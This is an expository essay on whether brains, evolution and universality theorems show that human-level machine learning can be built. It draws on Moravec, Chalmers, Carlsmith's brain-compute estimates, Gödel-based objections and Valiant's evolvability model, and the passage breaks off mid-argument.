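# Brains, evolution and universality theorems as arguments that human-level learning can be built

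## What an existence proof of human-level learning can show

An existence proof shows that something is possible by pointing to an instance of it or by showing that one must exist, even if no one knows how to make one. The term comes from mathematics, where such proofs often give no method for finding or constructing the thing. For example, no one has more than a few hundred thousand hairs on their head and London has millions of inhabitants, so at least two Londoners must have exactly the same number of hairs, but this argument doesn't help identify them.

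Three existence proofs recur in the debate over whether engineers can build machines with human-level learning. Human-level learning here means the ability to acquire new knowledge and skills in most of the domains humans master, from a similar amount of experience. The argument from brains is that human brains are physical systems that learn this way, so a physical system can. The argument from evolution is that natural selection produced those brains without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce something comparable. The argument from universality theorems is that neural networks, the kind of program behind most current AI, can represent almost any relation between inputs and outputs, so they can presumably represent the one that describes a human learner.

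### Birds and aircraft

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence to flight. Birds, bats and insects, he wrote, "clearly demonstrated the possibility before our culture mastered it". He thought nature had also produced several examples of intelligence, counting octopuses, crows, whales and elephants as well as people, so engineers could be confident of producing another.

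Inventors reasoned from birds in this way. In court testimony reprinted in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, Wilbur Wright recalled that people treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility". He said that he and his brother came to think otherwise because thousands of creatures with very different bodies flew every day. Mather's *Flying-Machines*, an 1885 survey of mostly failed designs, likewise concluded that nobody can call a successful flying machine impossible, because birds fly.

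Birds did not show people how to build a flying machine, though, or even what they still lacked. Decades before the Wrights, Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* called flight "theoretically practicable, but practically impracticable" because builders had no material as light and strong as a goose quill. Moravec, looking back, thought the difficulty was the engine, and joked that a shingle will fly with enough power for its weight. But in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright (1900) told his fellow experimenter that flight was possible without motors but not without knowledge and skill. He pointed out that the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. Wright had also watched buzzards and believed that they recovered their balance by twisting their wingtips. He meant to build that into his machine, so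 birds gave him part of a design as well as proof that flight was possible.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* supports Moravec's view. It plots the power-to-weight ratio of engines over time and finds that powered flight arrived at about the date when engines matched bird muscle. On this reading, engine progress determined the decade in which powered flight arrived, while insight and experiment determined who achieved it first. The post calls this weak evidence about AI, which seems right, because it concerns a single invention. Flight also required knowing how to steer, which a better engine would not have provided, and the Wrights spent three seasons working on gliders before they fitted a motor.

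Birds also misled one writer of the period, who argued that no flying machine was possible. Natural selection, he reasoned, had been perfecting the bird for ages and had never produced a flier much above fifty pounds, whereas a machine with its fuel and engineer would weigh at least three hundred. He mistook the best natural example for an upper limit. An existence proof shows that what the example does is possible, but leaves open whether anything beyond it is. *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?* (George, 2017) argues that brains show an intelligence with the brain's limited generality can exist, but are no evidence for one of unlimited power.

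An existence proof is useful even if it sets only a lower bound on what can be built, because many hoped-for inventions have no example in nature. In a later interview, published as *Hans Moravec*, Moravec contrasted intelligence with fusion power. Nobody has observed small-scale controlled fusion in nature, so it could be astronomically difficult or impossible, while every person is direct evidence that intelligence can arise in a few kilograms of matter.

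The existence of brains doesn't tell us when human-level learning will be built. Moravec estimated that the computers of the 1970s were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as vision. He thought engineers could close the gap in ten years and perhaps reach human equivalence by the next decade, but they did not. An unsigned reply to a related paper of his, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), carries the file initials JMC, those of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. The reply expresses doubt that the ideas of the day would suffice even with a billion times the processing power, but it also suggests that the computers of 1976 could achieve human-level intelligence with good enough programs. Moravec and his critic both thought human-level machine intelligence was possible, but they disagreed about what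 was missing, and the existence of brains could not settle that.

### Networks, computation and cost

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by numerical weights, an idea that Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, traces to neuroscience. Hidden units sit between the input and the output. Each one multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a signal that depends on the total. The output combines those signals in the same way. For example, a stairwell lamp with two switches is lit when exactly one switch is up. No single unit that only weighs the two switches can compute this rule, but a network with two hidden units can. One hidden unit responds when at least one switch is up, and the other responds when both are. The output gives the first unit a weight of +1 and the second a weight of −1, so it lights the lamp only when exactly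 one switch is up.

Engineers rarely set the weights by hand. Gradient descent trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction that most reduces its error. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight *w*, and the input 2 should give 6. With *w* = 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error is −16, so raising *w* reduces the error. Raising *w* by one tenth of the slope's size, or 1.6, takes it to 2.6 and reduces the squared error to 0.64. The next step takes *w* to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3. Training a large network uses the same procedure to adjust billions of weights at once.

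Data alone never determine how a learner should generalise. After 2, 4, 8, the next number could be 16 (keep doubling) or 14 (add 2, then 4, then 6), and both rules fit the first three numbers. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data. George thinks biological evolution found, by trial and error, a set of biases that suit this world and are specific enough to make learning fast but general enough to keep it versatile.

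A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a head that moves along an endless tape of symbols. A fixed table of rules determines what it writes at each step, which way it moves and when it stops. For example, a machine can add one to a number written as a row of 1s by moving right along the row, writing a 1 in the first blank square and halting. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure with pencil and paper, such as long multiplication. Nobody can prove it, because "fixed procedure" is an informal notion, but the rival formal definitions that mathematicians devised in the 1930s turned out to cover exactly the same functions. The thesis is only about such procedures, so it leaves open whether everything a physical object such as a brain does is computable.

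The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends on how much detail the simulation must include. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s with an extremely simple model and 1,200,000 FLOP/s with an electrically realistic one. For a brain of roughly 100 billion neurons, that comes to about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s with the simple model and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s with the realistic one, roughly a thousandfold difference.

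Some problems are solvable in principle but need more computation than any hardware will provide. A problem is called intractable if the resources needed to solve it grow too fast with its size to be practical. For example, a lock might open at only one setting of a row of on/off switches and give no hint when a guess is close. Twenty switches have about a million settings, which a computer can try in a moment, but a hundred switches have about 10<sup>30</sup>. A machine that tried 10<sup>18</sup> settings a second would need some 40,000 years to try them all.

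### Five claims

Someone who says that machines "can" learn as humans do may mean any of five things. For a neural network running on an ordinary computer, each claim requires the ones above it to be true but does not imply the next.

1. Human-level learning is physically possible. A physical process need not be computable: if radioactive decay is truly random, almost certainly no program generates the same endless sequence of clicks as a given Geiger counter.
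2. It is computable. A table with a random yes or no for every setting of 300 switches is finite, hence computable, but it has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, and no network of practical size could hold it.
3. It is representable in a network of practical size. A modest network can carry out a modern cipher with one fixed key, yet nobody knows a practical way to learn that key's behaviour from examples of plain and scrambled text.
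4. It is learnable with available data and compute. A network design could exist that would learn from a child's worth of experience on present hardware, and still lie undiscovered among astronomically many designs that would not.
5. It is findable by engineers. One working machine would establish this claim and the other four along with it.

The history of flight illustrates the gap between the last two. In 1899, Wilbur Wright first tested his twisting wings on a kite made of pine, cloth, shellac and string. People had owned such materials for centuries but lacked the design.

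The argument from brains mainly concerns whether human-level learning is physically possible. The universality theorems mainly concern whether a network can represent the functions required, and the argument from evolution whether a search can find such a system. The three give the least direct support to the claim that human-level abilities can be learned with available data and compute. A child learns from a few years of experience, but evolution supplied the starting structure of the child's brain, and a network with random initial weights lacks that structure.

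Much of the disagreement comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another. Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, made only the first claim when he said, in an interview quoted in Queensland Brain Institute's *How the brain inspires AI*, that the human brain is the only existing proof that the general intelligence his company wants to build is possible. George goes much further, writing that because brains exist, "we know that we will one day be able to build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the breadth of the human mind). This moves from the first claim on the list to the last. The last claim may well be true, but the existence of brains alone does not show it, and George himself thinks that evolving intelligence without built-in assumptions might be infeasible. Shulman and Bostrom, who lay out the evolutionary argument premise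 by premise, are stricter and hold that optimism about the ingenuity of engineers needs evidence from outside the argument.

### Performing like a human and learning like one

Human-level intelligence is performance at least equal to an average human's across most cognitive tasks, however the system acquired it. Human-level learning also limits how much training the system can use to reach that performance. Two chess players who reach the same rating, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, are equally good at chess, but the first is much better at learning it. Writers on existence proofs often mean human-level intelligence, which is the weaker target. Shulman and Bostrom, for example, define human-level AI as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, with no limit on training.

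George illustrates the difference with a flight researcher who ignores birds, maximises some measure of flight, and ends up with a catapult, which is useful and sometimes better than flying, but is not flight. His AI example was DeepMind's network for Atari video games, which learned by trial and error from the score and reached a "human level" at Breakout. The network's play collapsed when his team made small changes to the picture that people barely notice, even changes to its brightness. He proposed reserving "human-level" for tests that require learning from few examples, generalising to data unlike the training set, and coping with new questions or tasks. DeepMind (2017) conceded much of this at the time, and named a key challenge as the ability to transfer knowledge, as a driver does in an unfamiliar car. The Breakout result is far too old to count against present systems, but George's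 criteria still describe learning better than a score does.

Center on Long-Term Risk's post gives a reason to doubt that the difference matters in practice. A bird that used energy as wastefully as an aeroplane would soon die, yet aeroplanes work fine, and a machine that learns wastefully might too. The post also gives the best reply its author could think of. Data are plentiful for driving trucks or answering calls, but not for running a company or designing a new kind of chip. A slow learner in those jobs would make ruinous mistakes, or its skills would be obsolete before it had mastered them. The author calls this a good argument but does not yet accept it, and suspects that someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible argument against aeroplanes from the energy efficiency of birds.

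The aeroplane may be the right comparison for the economic effects of AI, but not for whether machines can learn as well as humans, because that question is about efficiency. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI Still Cannot Match the Human Brain* reports that Hassabis told a summit in New Delhi in 2026 that AI still lags far behind the human brain in efficiency, which can mean energy as well as data. Even for data alone, the comparison depends on when the count begins. A count of what a child has seen and heard since birth leaves out whatever natural selection had already built into the brain, and a network that starts from random weights has to get the equivalent from its training data or its designers.

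## The argument from brains

The parts of a human brain obey physical laws, so another physical system whose parts affected one another in the same way should learn as well as a person does. Most people who make this argument also think the other system could be a computer running a suitable program. That doesn't follow from the brain being physical, and much of the dispute is about whether it is true.

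### Nerve nets and child machines

*A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) gave the argument an early mathematical basis. McCulloch and Pitts reasoned that a neuron either fires or does not, so its firing can represent a statement that is true or false at a given moment. Connected neurons can then compute "and", "or" and "not". To make this exact, they assumed that a fixed number of incoming signals makes a neuron fire, that a single inhibitory signal prevents it from firing, that only delays at synapses (the junctions between neurons) matter, and that the wiring never changes.

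McCulloch and Pitts illustrated the method by designing a small net that reproduces an illusion. A cold object feels hot if it touches the skin briefly, but only cold if it stays longer. The net's "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. Its "cold" neuron fires only if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps. They remarked, without giving the proof, that a net that can read and write on a tape can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. Without the tape it can compute only some of those things, much as a person without paper gets stuck on long multiplication.

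Brains do change their wiring when they learn, however. McCulloch and Pitts showed that a fixed net with loops can do whatever their nets with alterable connections can, because activity circling a loop preserves a trace of what happened earlier. They did not believe that real brains learn this way. Because learning can survive sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma, they took it to be a lasting change. They showed mathematically that very simple neuron-like parts are enough for computation, but did not establish whether a brain is a net of that kind.

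Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, pointed out that one digital computer, given enough storage and speed, can imitate any machine that moves between separate, definite states. To make a thinking machine, he suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped there was little enough mechanism to make the programming easy. He guessed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a child.

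Turing proposed human-level learning in the strict sense, since his machine would reach adult ability on roughly a child's education. But he proposed to design the learner, and that looks easy only if a child's brain is like a mostly blank notebook, as he suggested. People who think infants inherit a great deal of structure reject that comparison.

### Chalmers's premises

Copying a brain avoids the need to know how much mechanism it contains. The philosopher David Chalmers built his version of the argument on whole brain emulation, a simulation of a brain's internal processes detailed enough to reproduce its typical behaviour. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives three premises:

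1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI, meaning a system at least as intelligent as an average human.

He concludes that there will be AI before long, meaning within centuries, unless a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest stops people from using the capacity to build it. In the same article, he says he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but puts the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one-half.

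Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways. Every organ appears to be a machine in this sense, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain.

He defends the premise about emulation in two ways. First, he argues that a simulation can in principle follow the smallest physical processes as closely as anyone likes, so it can follow any machine made of them. Second, he says that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no obvious limit. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith attack this premise, denying that anyone can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a brain.

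The last premise is close to a definition, because Chalmers counts anything that reproduces the approximate patterns of a person's behaviour as intelligent, and an emulation does this. For human-level learning, however, that behaviour has to include learning. An emulation that copied an adult's synapses and then held them fixed might talk well about the adult's past but, like some patients with amnesia, could not form new lasting memories. To count as a human-level learner, it would also have to reproduce the slow changes by which experience alters a brain.

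### What reductionism has to supply

The argument relies on reductionism, here meaning the view that what a brain does depends on its parts and the laws that govern them. If so, a system with equivalent parts in an equivalent arrangement will do the same things, apart from differences due to chance. Building such a system wouldn't require first explaining memory or reasoning in terms of neurons, just as a scribe can copy a book in a language he can't read, as long as he reproduces every mark that matters.

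Neurons may be the wrong level at which to describe a brain, however. Besides sending signals across synapses, brain cells exchange gases and other chemicals that drift through the surrounding tissue. Neighbouring neurons may also affect one another through their electric fields, and cells other than neurons may help process information. If we can't tell which of these details matter, we have to copy them all. If any of them is essential, the argument still holds at a finer level of detail, but the copy is harder to make and takes more computation to run.

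A fairly coarse level of detail may be enough. Carlsmith (2020) argues in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the cell sends to others. A model that gets those signals right can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. This seems right, but a modeller still has to find out which internal processes change the signals, including those that do so only after hours or days.

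### The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

Describing a brain at a finer level helps to emulate it only if a computer can simulate what happens at that level. The Church–Turing thesis does not guarantee this, because it covers only pencil-and-paper procedures. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) made a stronger conjecture, now known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. He proposed that a single universal computer, working by "finite means", could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. "Finite means" requires, roughly, that each step takes some minimum time, involves only a finite part of the machine and follows a rule that someone could write out in full.

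A simulation is perfect in Deutsch's sense if no experiment on its inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original, even statistically. Under this definition, a simulation of a random process only has to match its statistics. A computer with a source of random numbers can produce clicks with practically the same statistics as a Geiger counter's, and an emulated brain doesn't need to match the original more closely than that.

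A Turing machine does not meet this standard if classical physics is true. A pendulum's angle can take any value in a continuous range, but a finite input on a tape has only finitely many digits, so the machine can only approximate the pendulum. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and showed that it can perfectly simulate any realistic system with a finite-dimensional state space (roughly, one with finitely many distinguishable states). He wrote that it "must remain open" whether all finite systems in nature are like this.

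The principle is a conjecture about physics and could be false. Deutsch compared its standing to that of the conservation of energy. No single observation could refute it, but a well-tested theory that contradicted it would. A physical device that computes what no Turing machine can would not be a paradox, and the general rules of quantum theory alone do not exclude one. Deutsch argued that the principle is consistent with what physicists know of the interactions in nature.

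An emulation probably doesn't need to be perfect. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a neuron's voltage carries only 6 or 7 bits, or about a hundred distinguishable levels, because noise hides smaller differences. Small errors might grow until the emulation and the original brain were thinking about different things, but slightly different noise in the original brain would also change the course of its thoughts.

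Even if the principle is true, the simulation may need far more time or memory than is practical. Deutsch's quantum computer can compute only functions that a Turing machine can also compute. But a Turing machine that imitates 300 interacting two-state particles by brute force may have to keep track of 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, far more than any computer could store. The principle is relevant to whether human-level learning is computable, but not to whether a network of practical size could represent it.

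### How much computation a brain needs

Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the tasks a brain performs, and consulted more than thirty experts. For the estimate he trusts most, he multiplies the number of spikes (pulses that neurons send) arriving at synapses each second by the number of FLOPs needed to model each arrival.

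| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10<sup>14</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes through synapses per second | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| FLOPs per spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>17</sup> |

The firing rates look low, since some neurons can fire more than a hundred times a second. Carlsmith justifies them mainly by the brain's limited energy supply. He cites an estimate that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

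The low figure of one FLOP per spike comes from the simplest model of a synapse, in which an arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount. Computing this change takes one addition. In a real synapse, channels open and close over milliseconds, and one engineer Carlsmith cites allows 40 FLOPs for modelling this alone. A hundred FLOPs per spike would leave some room for further complications.

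The brain also has processes that determine when neurons fire and that change synapses as it learns. Carlsmith finds it plausible that 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s would cover these too. He thinks 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is needed below 10%. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

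When Carlsmith wrote, an Nvidia V100 chip costing about $10,000 performed about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about a billion dollars, performed 4 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, is rated at more than 4 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the 8-bit precision that Carlsmith thinks adequate. By that rating, one B200 exceeds his central estimate, and a cluster of 100,000 exceeds the top of his range by a factor of several thousand.

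The comparison changes for memory, because storing one byte for each synapse takes 100 to 1,000 terabytes and a B200 holds just under 200 gigabytes. The synapses alone would fill roughly 500 to 5,000 chips. Carlsmith mentions that the researcher Eugene Izhikevich could not store all the synapses in his brain simulation and had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step. Moving the data between chips fast enough would also be a problem. Still, AI companies already run clusters far larger than 5,000 chips, so if Carlsmith's range is about right, raw hardware no longer looks like the main obstacle.

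The range might be much too low for an emulation, which has to work the way a brain does. Carlsmith reports an informal poll at a workshop on whole brain emulation in which most attendees expected the necessary level of detail to require between 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s. The attendees were not a random sample, but they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the difficulty. Carlsmith also cites an estimate that simulating the random behaviour of single molecules would take about 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP/s, more than 10<sup>22</sup> times what 100,000 B200s can do. This weakens Chalmers's appeal to simulating the smallest physical processes. The method may work in principle, but nobody will emulate a brain that way within centuries on anything like present hardware, so his second premise depends on finding a coarser level that is good enough.

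### Gödel's theorem and Penrose's physics

The best-known argument that no computer can match the human mind starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The philosopher J. R. Lucas proposed the argument in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed it.

1. Suppose that a machine can prove exactly the statements of arithmetic that a certain mathematician can prove. Because the machine follows fixed rules, its results are the theorems of some formal system *F*, a set of axioms with rules for deriving consequences.
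2. Gödel showed how to construct from *F* an arithmetical statement *G* that is true exactly when *F* does not prove *G*.
3. If *F* is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, then *F* does not prove *G*. So *G* is true.
4. The mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that *G* is true.
5. The mathematician can therefore prove something that the machine can't, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning applies to any machine, so no machine matches the mathematician.

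Step 4 is the weak point. Step 3 shows only that *G* is true *if F is consistent*, and the machine can prove that conditional too. To conclude *G*, the mathematician must know that *F* is consistent. That may be easy for a short list of familiar axioms. But a system that captured everything a mathematician can prove might be as complicated as a description of the mathematician's brain, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it was consistent. It might well be inconsistent, since mathematicians make mistakes.

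Turing had considered an objection of this kind eleven years before Lucas's paper. He replied that Gödel's and similar results limit every particular machine, but that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits. A person who outwits one machine has not outwitted all machines at once, and some other machine may be cleverer. The same kind of argument also applies to Lucas. Other people can see that "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" is true, but Lucas can't consistently say so, and this is no evidence that their minds are superior to his.

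Penrose's version avoids some of these difficulties by setting aside ordinary mistakes and considering only what mathematicians can establish beyond doubt. It supports the conclusion that mathematicians are not using a procedure they could *know* to be sound. They might still be using a sound procedure that is too complicated for them to recognise as sound. Penrose finds that implausible, but there was no selection pressure for people to have brains whose workings they could check.

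Penrose concluded that thought is not computable, so he looked for a physical process that is not computable either. Ordinary quantum mechanics does not provide one, since Deutsch's universal quantum computer computes only the functions that Turing machines compute. Penrose suggested that the collapse of a quantum state, which physicists do not fully understand, is such a process and that brains use it. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside cells. Many physicists doubt that delicate quantum states could last long enough in a warm, wet brain to affect how neurons fire. Carlsmith sets quantum proposals aside and assumes that ordinary computers suffice, an assumption he describes as widely shared.

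Chalmers points out that Penrose's proposal would not make artificial intelligence impossible even if it were correct. Penrose thinks that the brain is a mechanical system that uses unusual physics, and engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same physics. Chalmers's argument doesn't require AI to be a classical computer, or a computer at all. But this reply gives up the claim that human-level learning is computable and keeps only the claim that it is physically possible, so it doesn't support the view that a neural network running on ordinary chips could achieve it.

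### Dreyfus and Searle

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the AI research of the 1960s and 1970s, in which many researchers tried to write down human knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. An experienced driver doesn't consult a rule about when to change gear, and Dreyfus thought that skills like this could not be reduced to rules. Chalmers replies that Dreyfus still allows for the possibility that the brain is a mechanical system, perhaps one that works like a neural network.

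A neural network on a computer follows rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but these need not be rules about gears or roads. Similarly, a weather simulation uses equations to model a storm, although the storm itself does no calculation. Dreyfus's objection therefore applies to one way of designing a mind, but has little force against copying a brain or training a network.

John Searle accepted for the sake of argument that a program might behave just like a person, but denied that this would give it a mind. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a closed room and using a rulebook to answer messages in Chinese. The answers convince Chinese speakers outside that whoever wrote them understands the language, but the person doesn't. Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding.

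Another philosopher, Ned Block, imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length and answers by looking up the reply. It would seem intelligent, but nothing about how it worked would be intelligent.

Chalmers disagrees with both philosophers. He holds that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have the same understanding and consciousness, and Block's machine has nothing like that structure. But his argument doesn't depend on this view. He stipulates that intelligence should be judged by behaviour alone, since machines that act as if they were highly intelligent will transform the world whatever happens inside them.

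That move is even easier to justify for human-level learning. Suppose Searle's rulebook includes instructions for revising itself that let the room pick up new words as quickly as a person does. Then it learns words as well as a person does, whether or not anything in it understands them. Block's machine could pass a behavioural test in principle, but its store of conversations would be far too large to build.

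The remaining objection is that the brain is not a mechanical system. Someone might hold that a non-physical mind acts on the brain in ways no simulation could reproduce. Chalmers, who has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is not physical, finds little evidence for this stronger claim, though he doesn't regard the question as settled. If such a mind exists and engineers can't create or imitate it, human-level AI may be impossible.

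### Copying a brain and designing a learner

A good enough copy of a brain would have the brain's inductive biases and would learn from as little experience as the brain does, even if nobody understood how. An emulated newborn would be a child machine with its learning mechanism already in place. It would still need an education, and a real or simulated body to learn with. Researchers have not yet emulated a human brain, but the argument gives a fairly clear account of why an emulation should work.

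The case is much weaker for a learner of a different design. Carlsmith compares his estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge to work out how many a new one would take. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough and fewer might do, but the builder still has to work out how to arrange them. The same is true of FLOPs. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, the first eighteen years of a person's life come to about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which 100,000 B200s running at their rated speed could perform in under half an hour. If the estimate is right, that much computation is enough to turn a newborn into an adult, but only when it starts from a newborn's brain.

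The amount of computation a brain uses is a poor guide to how much it would take to find a different system that does as well, which may be far more. Training a network means running it many times. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that took about a billion times as much computation to train as it uses to classify one picture.

Watching what people do won't reveal the brain's design either, because, as McCulloch and Pitts observed, many different nets can produce the same behaviour. This suggests that the brain's design may be one of many that would work, but engineers would still have to find one. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He still thought that people could probably produce AI through learning or artificial evolution, and he offered a separate argument, from evolution, that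 they can succeed without copying a brain.

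## The argument from evolution

People, unlike natural selection, can plan ahead, so they should be able to produce intelligence much faster than it did. Chalmers turns this thought into an argument with two premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.

The argument leaves the method open. One possibility is artificial evolution, which means breeding programs by variation and selection.

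Chalmers notes that one could resist the second premise by arguing that evolution might have needed divine help, a non-mechanical process, a history too complex to repeat, or enormous luck. He therefore adds to both premises that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously", so anyone who believes in divine help or extraordinary luck must reject the first premise instead. This makes the argument clearer, but the first premise is no longer a plain fact of biology, because it now includes the claim that extraordinary luck played no part.

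Chalmers claims only that the argument makes a prima facie case. He concedes that AI had proved surprisingly difficult by every method tried, including artificial evolution.

### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom break Chalmers's second premise into smaller steps and find two different arguments in it. The argument from problem difficulty uses evolution to judge how hard it is to create intelligence by any method:

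1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If that is non-hard for evolution, then producing human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms is about one particular method. A genetic algorithm is a program that makes altered copies of candidate solutions, tests them, and keeps the best for the next round. This argument starts from the same two premises but continues differently:

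3. Before long, computers will be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as it took to produce human intelligence.
4. So genetic algorithms will before long produce systems with human-level intelligence.

"Non-hard" means roughly that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, so intelligence evolves on most planets with life. Both arguments fail if evolution produced human intelligence only by a fluke. Human existence can't rule that out, because anyone able to ask the question must live where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was.

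If the evolution of human intelligence was not a fluke, the argument from problem difficulty depends mostly on the inference from what evolution did to what engineers can do. Shulman and Bostrom point out that too much confidence in engineers would make the rest of the argument pointless, because clever enough engineers could solve even problems that are extremely difficult for evolution. The argument from evolutionary algorithms requires much less ingenuity from engineers, because they can run an evolutionary search instead of designing intelligence themselves. It depends instead on how much computation that search would take.

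### Evolution as an algorithm

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in his 1995 book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* that natural selection is an algorithm, a procedure made of steps so simple that none of them takes any intelligence. It requires that offspring differ slightly from their parents (variation) but mostly resemble them (inheritance), and that some of the differences affect how many offspring they leave in turn (selection). Anything that meets these conditions will evolve, whether it is made of DNA or computer code.

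A lock with a hundred switches shows how much selection can achieve. Someone who gets no hint may have to try 10<sup>30</sup> settings. But if the door opens a little further for each switch in the right position, they can flip switches at random, undo any flip that closes the door a little, and open the lock after a few hundred tries. They don't need to know how the lock works.

The argument from evolution therefore depends largely on whether partial success brings a partial reward. Darwin thought it plausible that the eye had evolved only because eyes vary slightly and a slightly better eye is already useful. The argument assumes that intelligence also varies slightly and that small improvements in it are useful.

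Calling evolution a search can be misleading, because evolution has no goal. Dennett stressed that an algorithm can produce people without being an algorithm *for* producing people. *The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* treats evolution as a huge optimisation in which each species is one approximate solution, with the similar caveat that evolution does not strictly provide solutions.

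### Valiant's model of evolvability

Describing evolution as an algorithm doesn't show what evolution can find in the time available. In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant set out to determine which mechanisms can evolve in realistic populations and timespans without unlikely events.

He represents an organism's circumstances as a list of *n* conditions, each of which either holds or doesn't. An ideal function *f* gives the best response to every combination of conditions, +1 for acting and −1 for not acting. The organism has a circuit *r* that gives its actual response. If *D*(*x*) is how often combination *x* occurs, the circuit's performance is

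Perf(*r*) = Σ *f*(*x*) *r*(*x*) *D*(*x*), summed over all combinations *x*.

Performance is the share of correct responses minus the share of mistakes, so it ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose a cell should make a protective protein only when its surroundings are both hot and acidic, but its current circuit makes the protein whenever they are hot. If all four combinations of heat and acidity are equally common, the circuit is right in three and wrong in one, so its performance is (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5.

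One generation in the model goes as follows:

1. The population contains a limited number of mutants of the present circuit.
2. Each mutant meets a limited number of situations, which give an estimate of its performance.
3. If some mutants beat the present circuit by more than a set margin, one of them replaces it. If none does, a mutant that is about equally good replaces it, or the circuit stays as it is.

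In the example, a mutant that also requires acidity scores 1 and takes over.

Valiant calls a class of ideal functions evolvable if repeating these steps from any starting circuit brings performance, with high probability, as close to 1 as desired. The population, the number of situations and the number of generations may grow only polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of *n* and of the accuracy required). With 100 conditions, *n*<sup>2</sup> is 10,000, which is feasible for a population, whereas 2<sup>*n*</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>, which is not.

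He proves that rules of the form "act only if all of these conditions hold" are evolvable when every combination of conditions is equally common. About *n*<sup>2</sup> mutants per generation are enough, each of which adds, removes or swaps one condition. Selection can favour an irrelevant condition at first and remove it later. Suppose the ideal rule has three conditions and the organism starts by always acting, which is wrong in seven cases out of eight. Adding a condition that is not one of the three makes it act half as often, and it is then wrong in only half of all cases.

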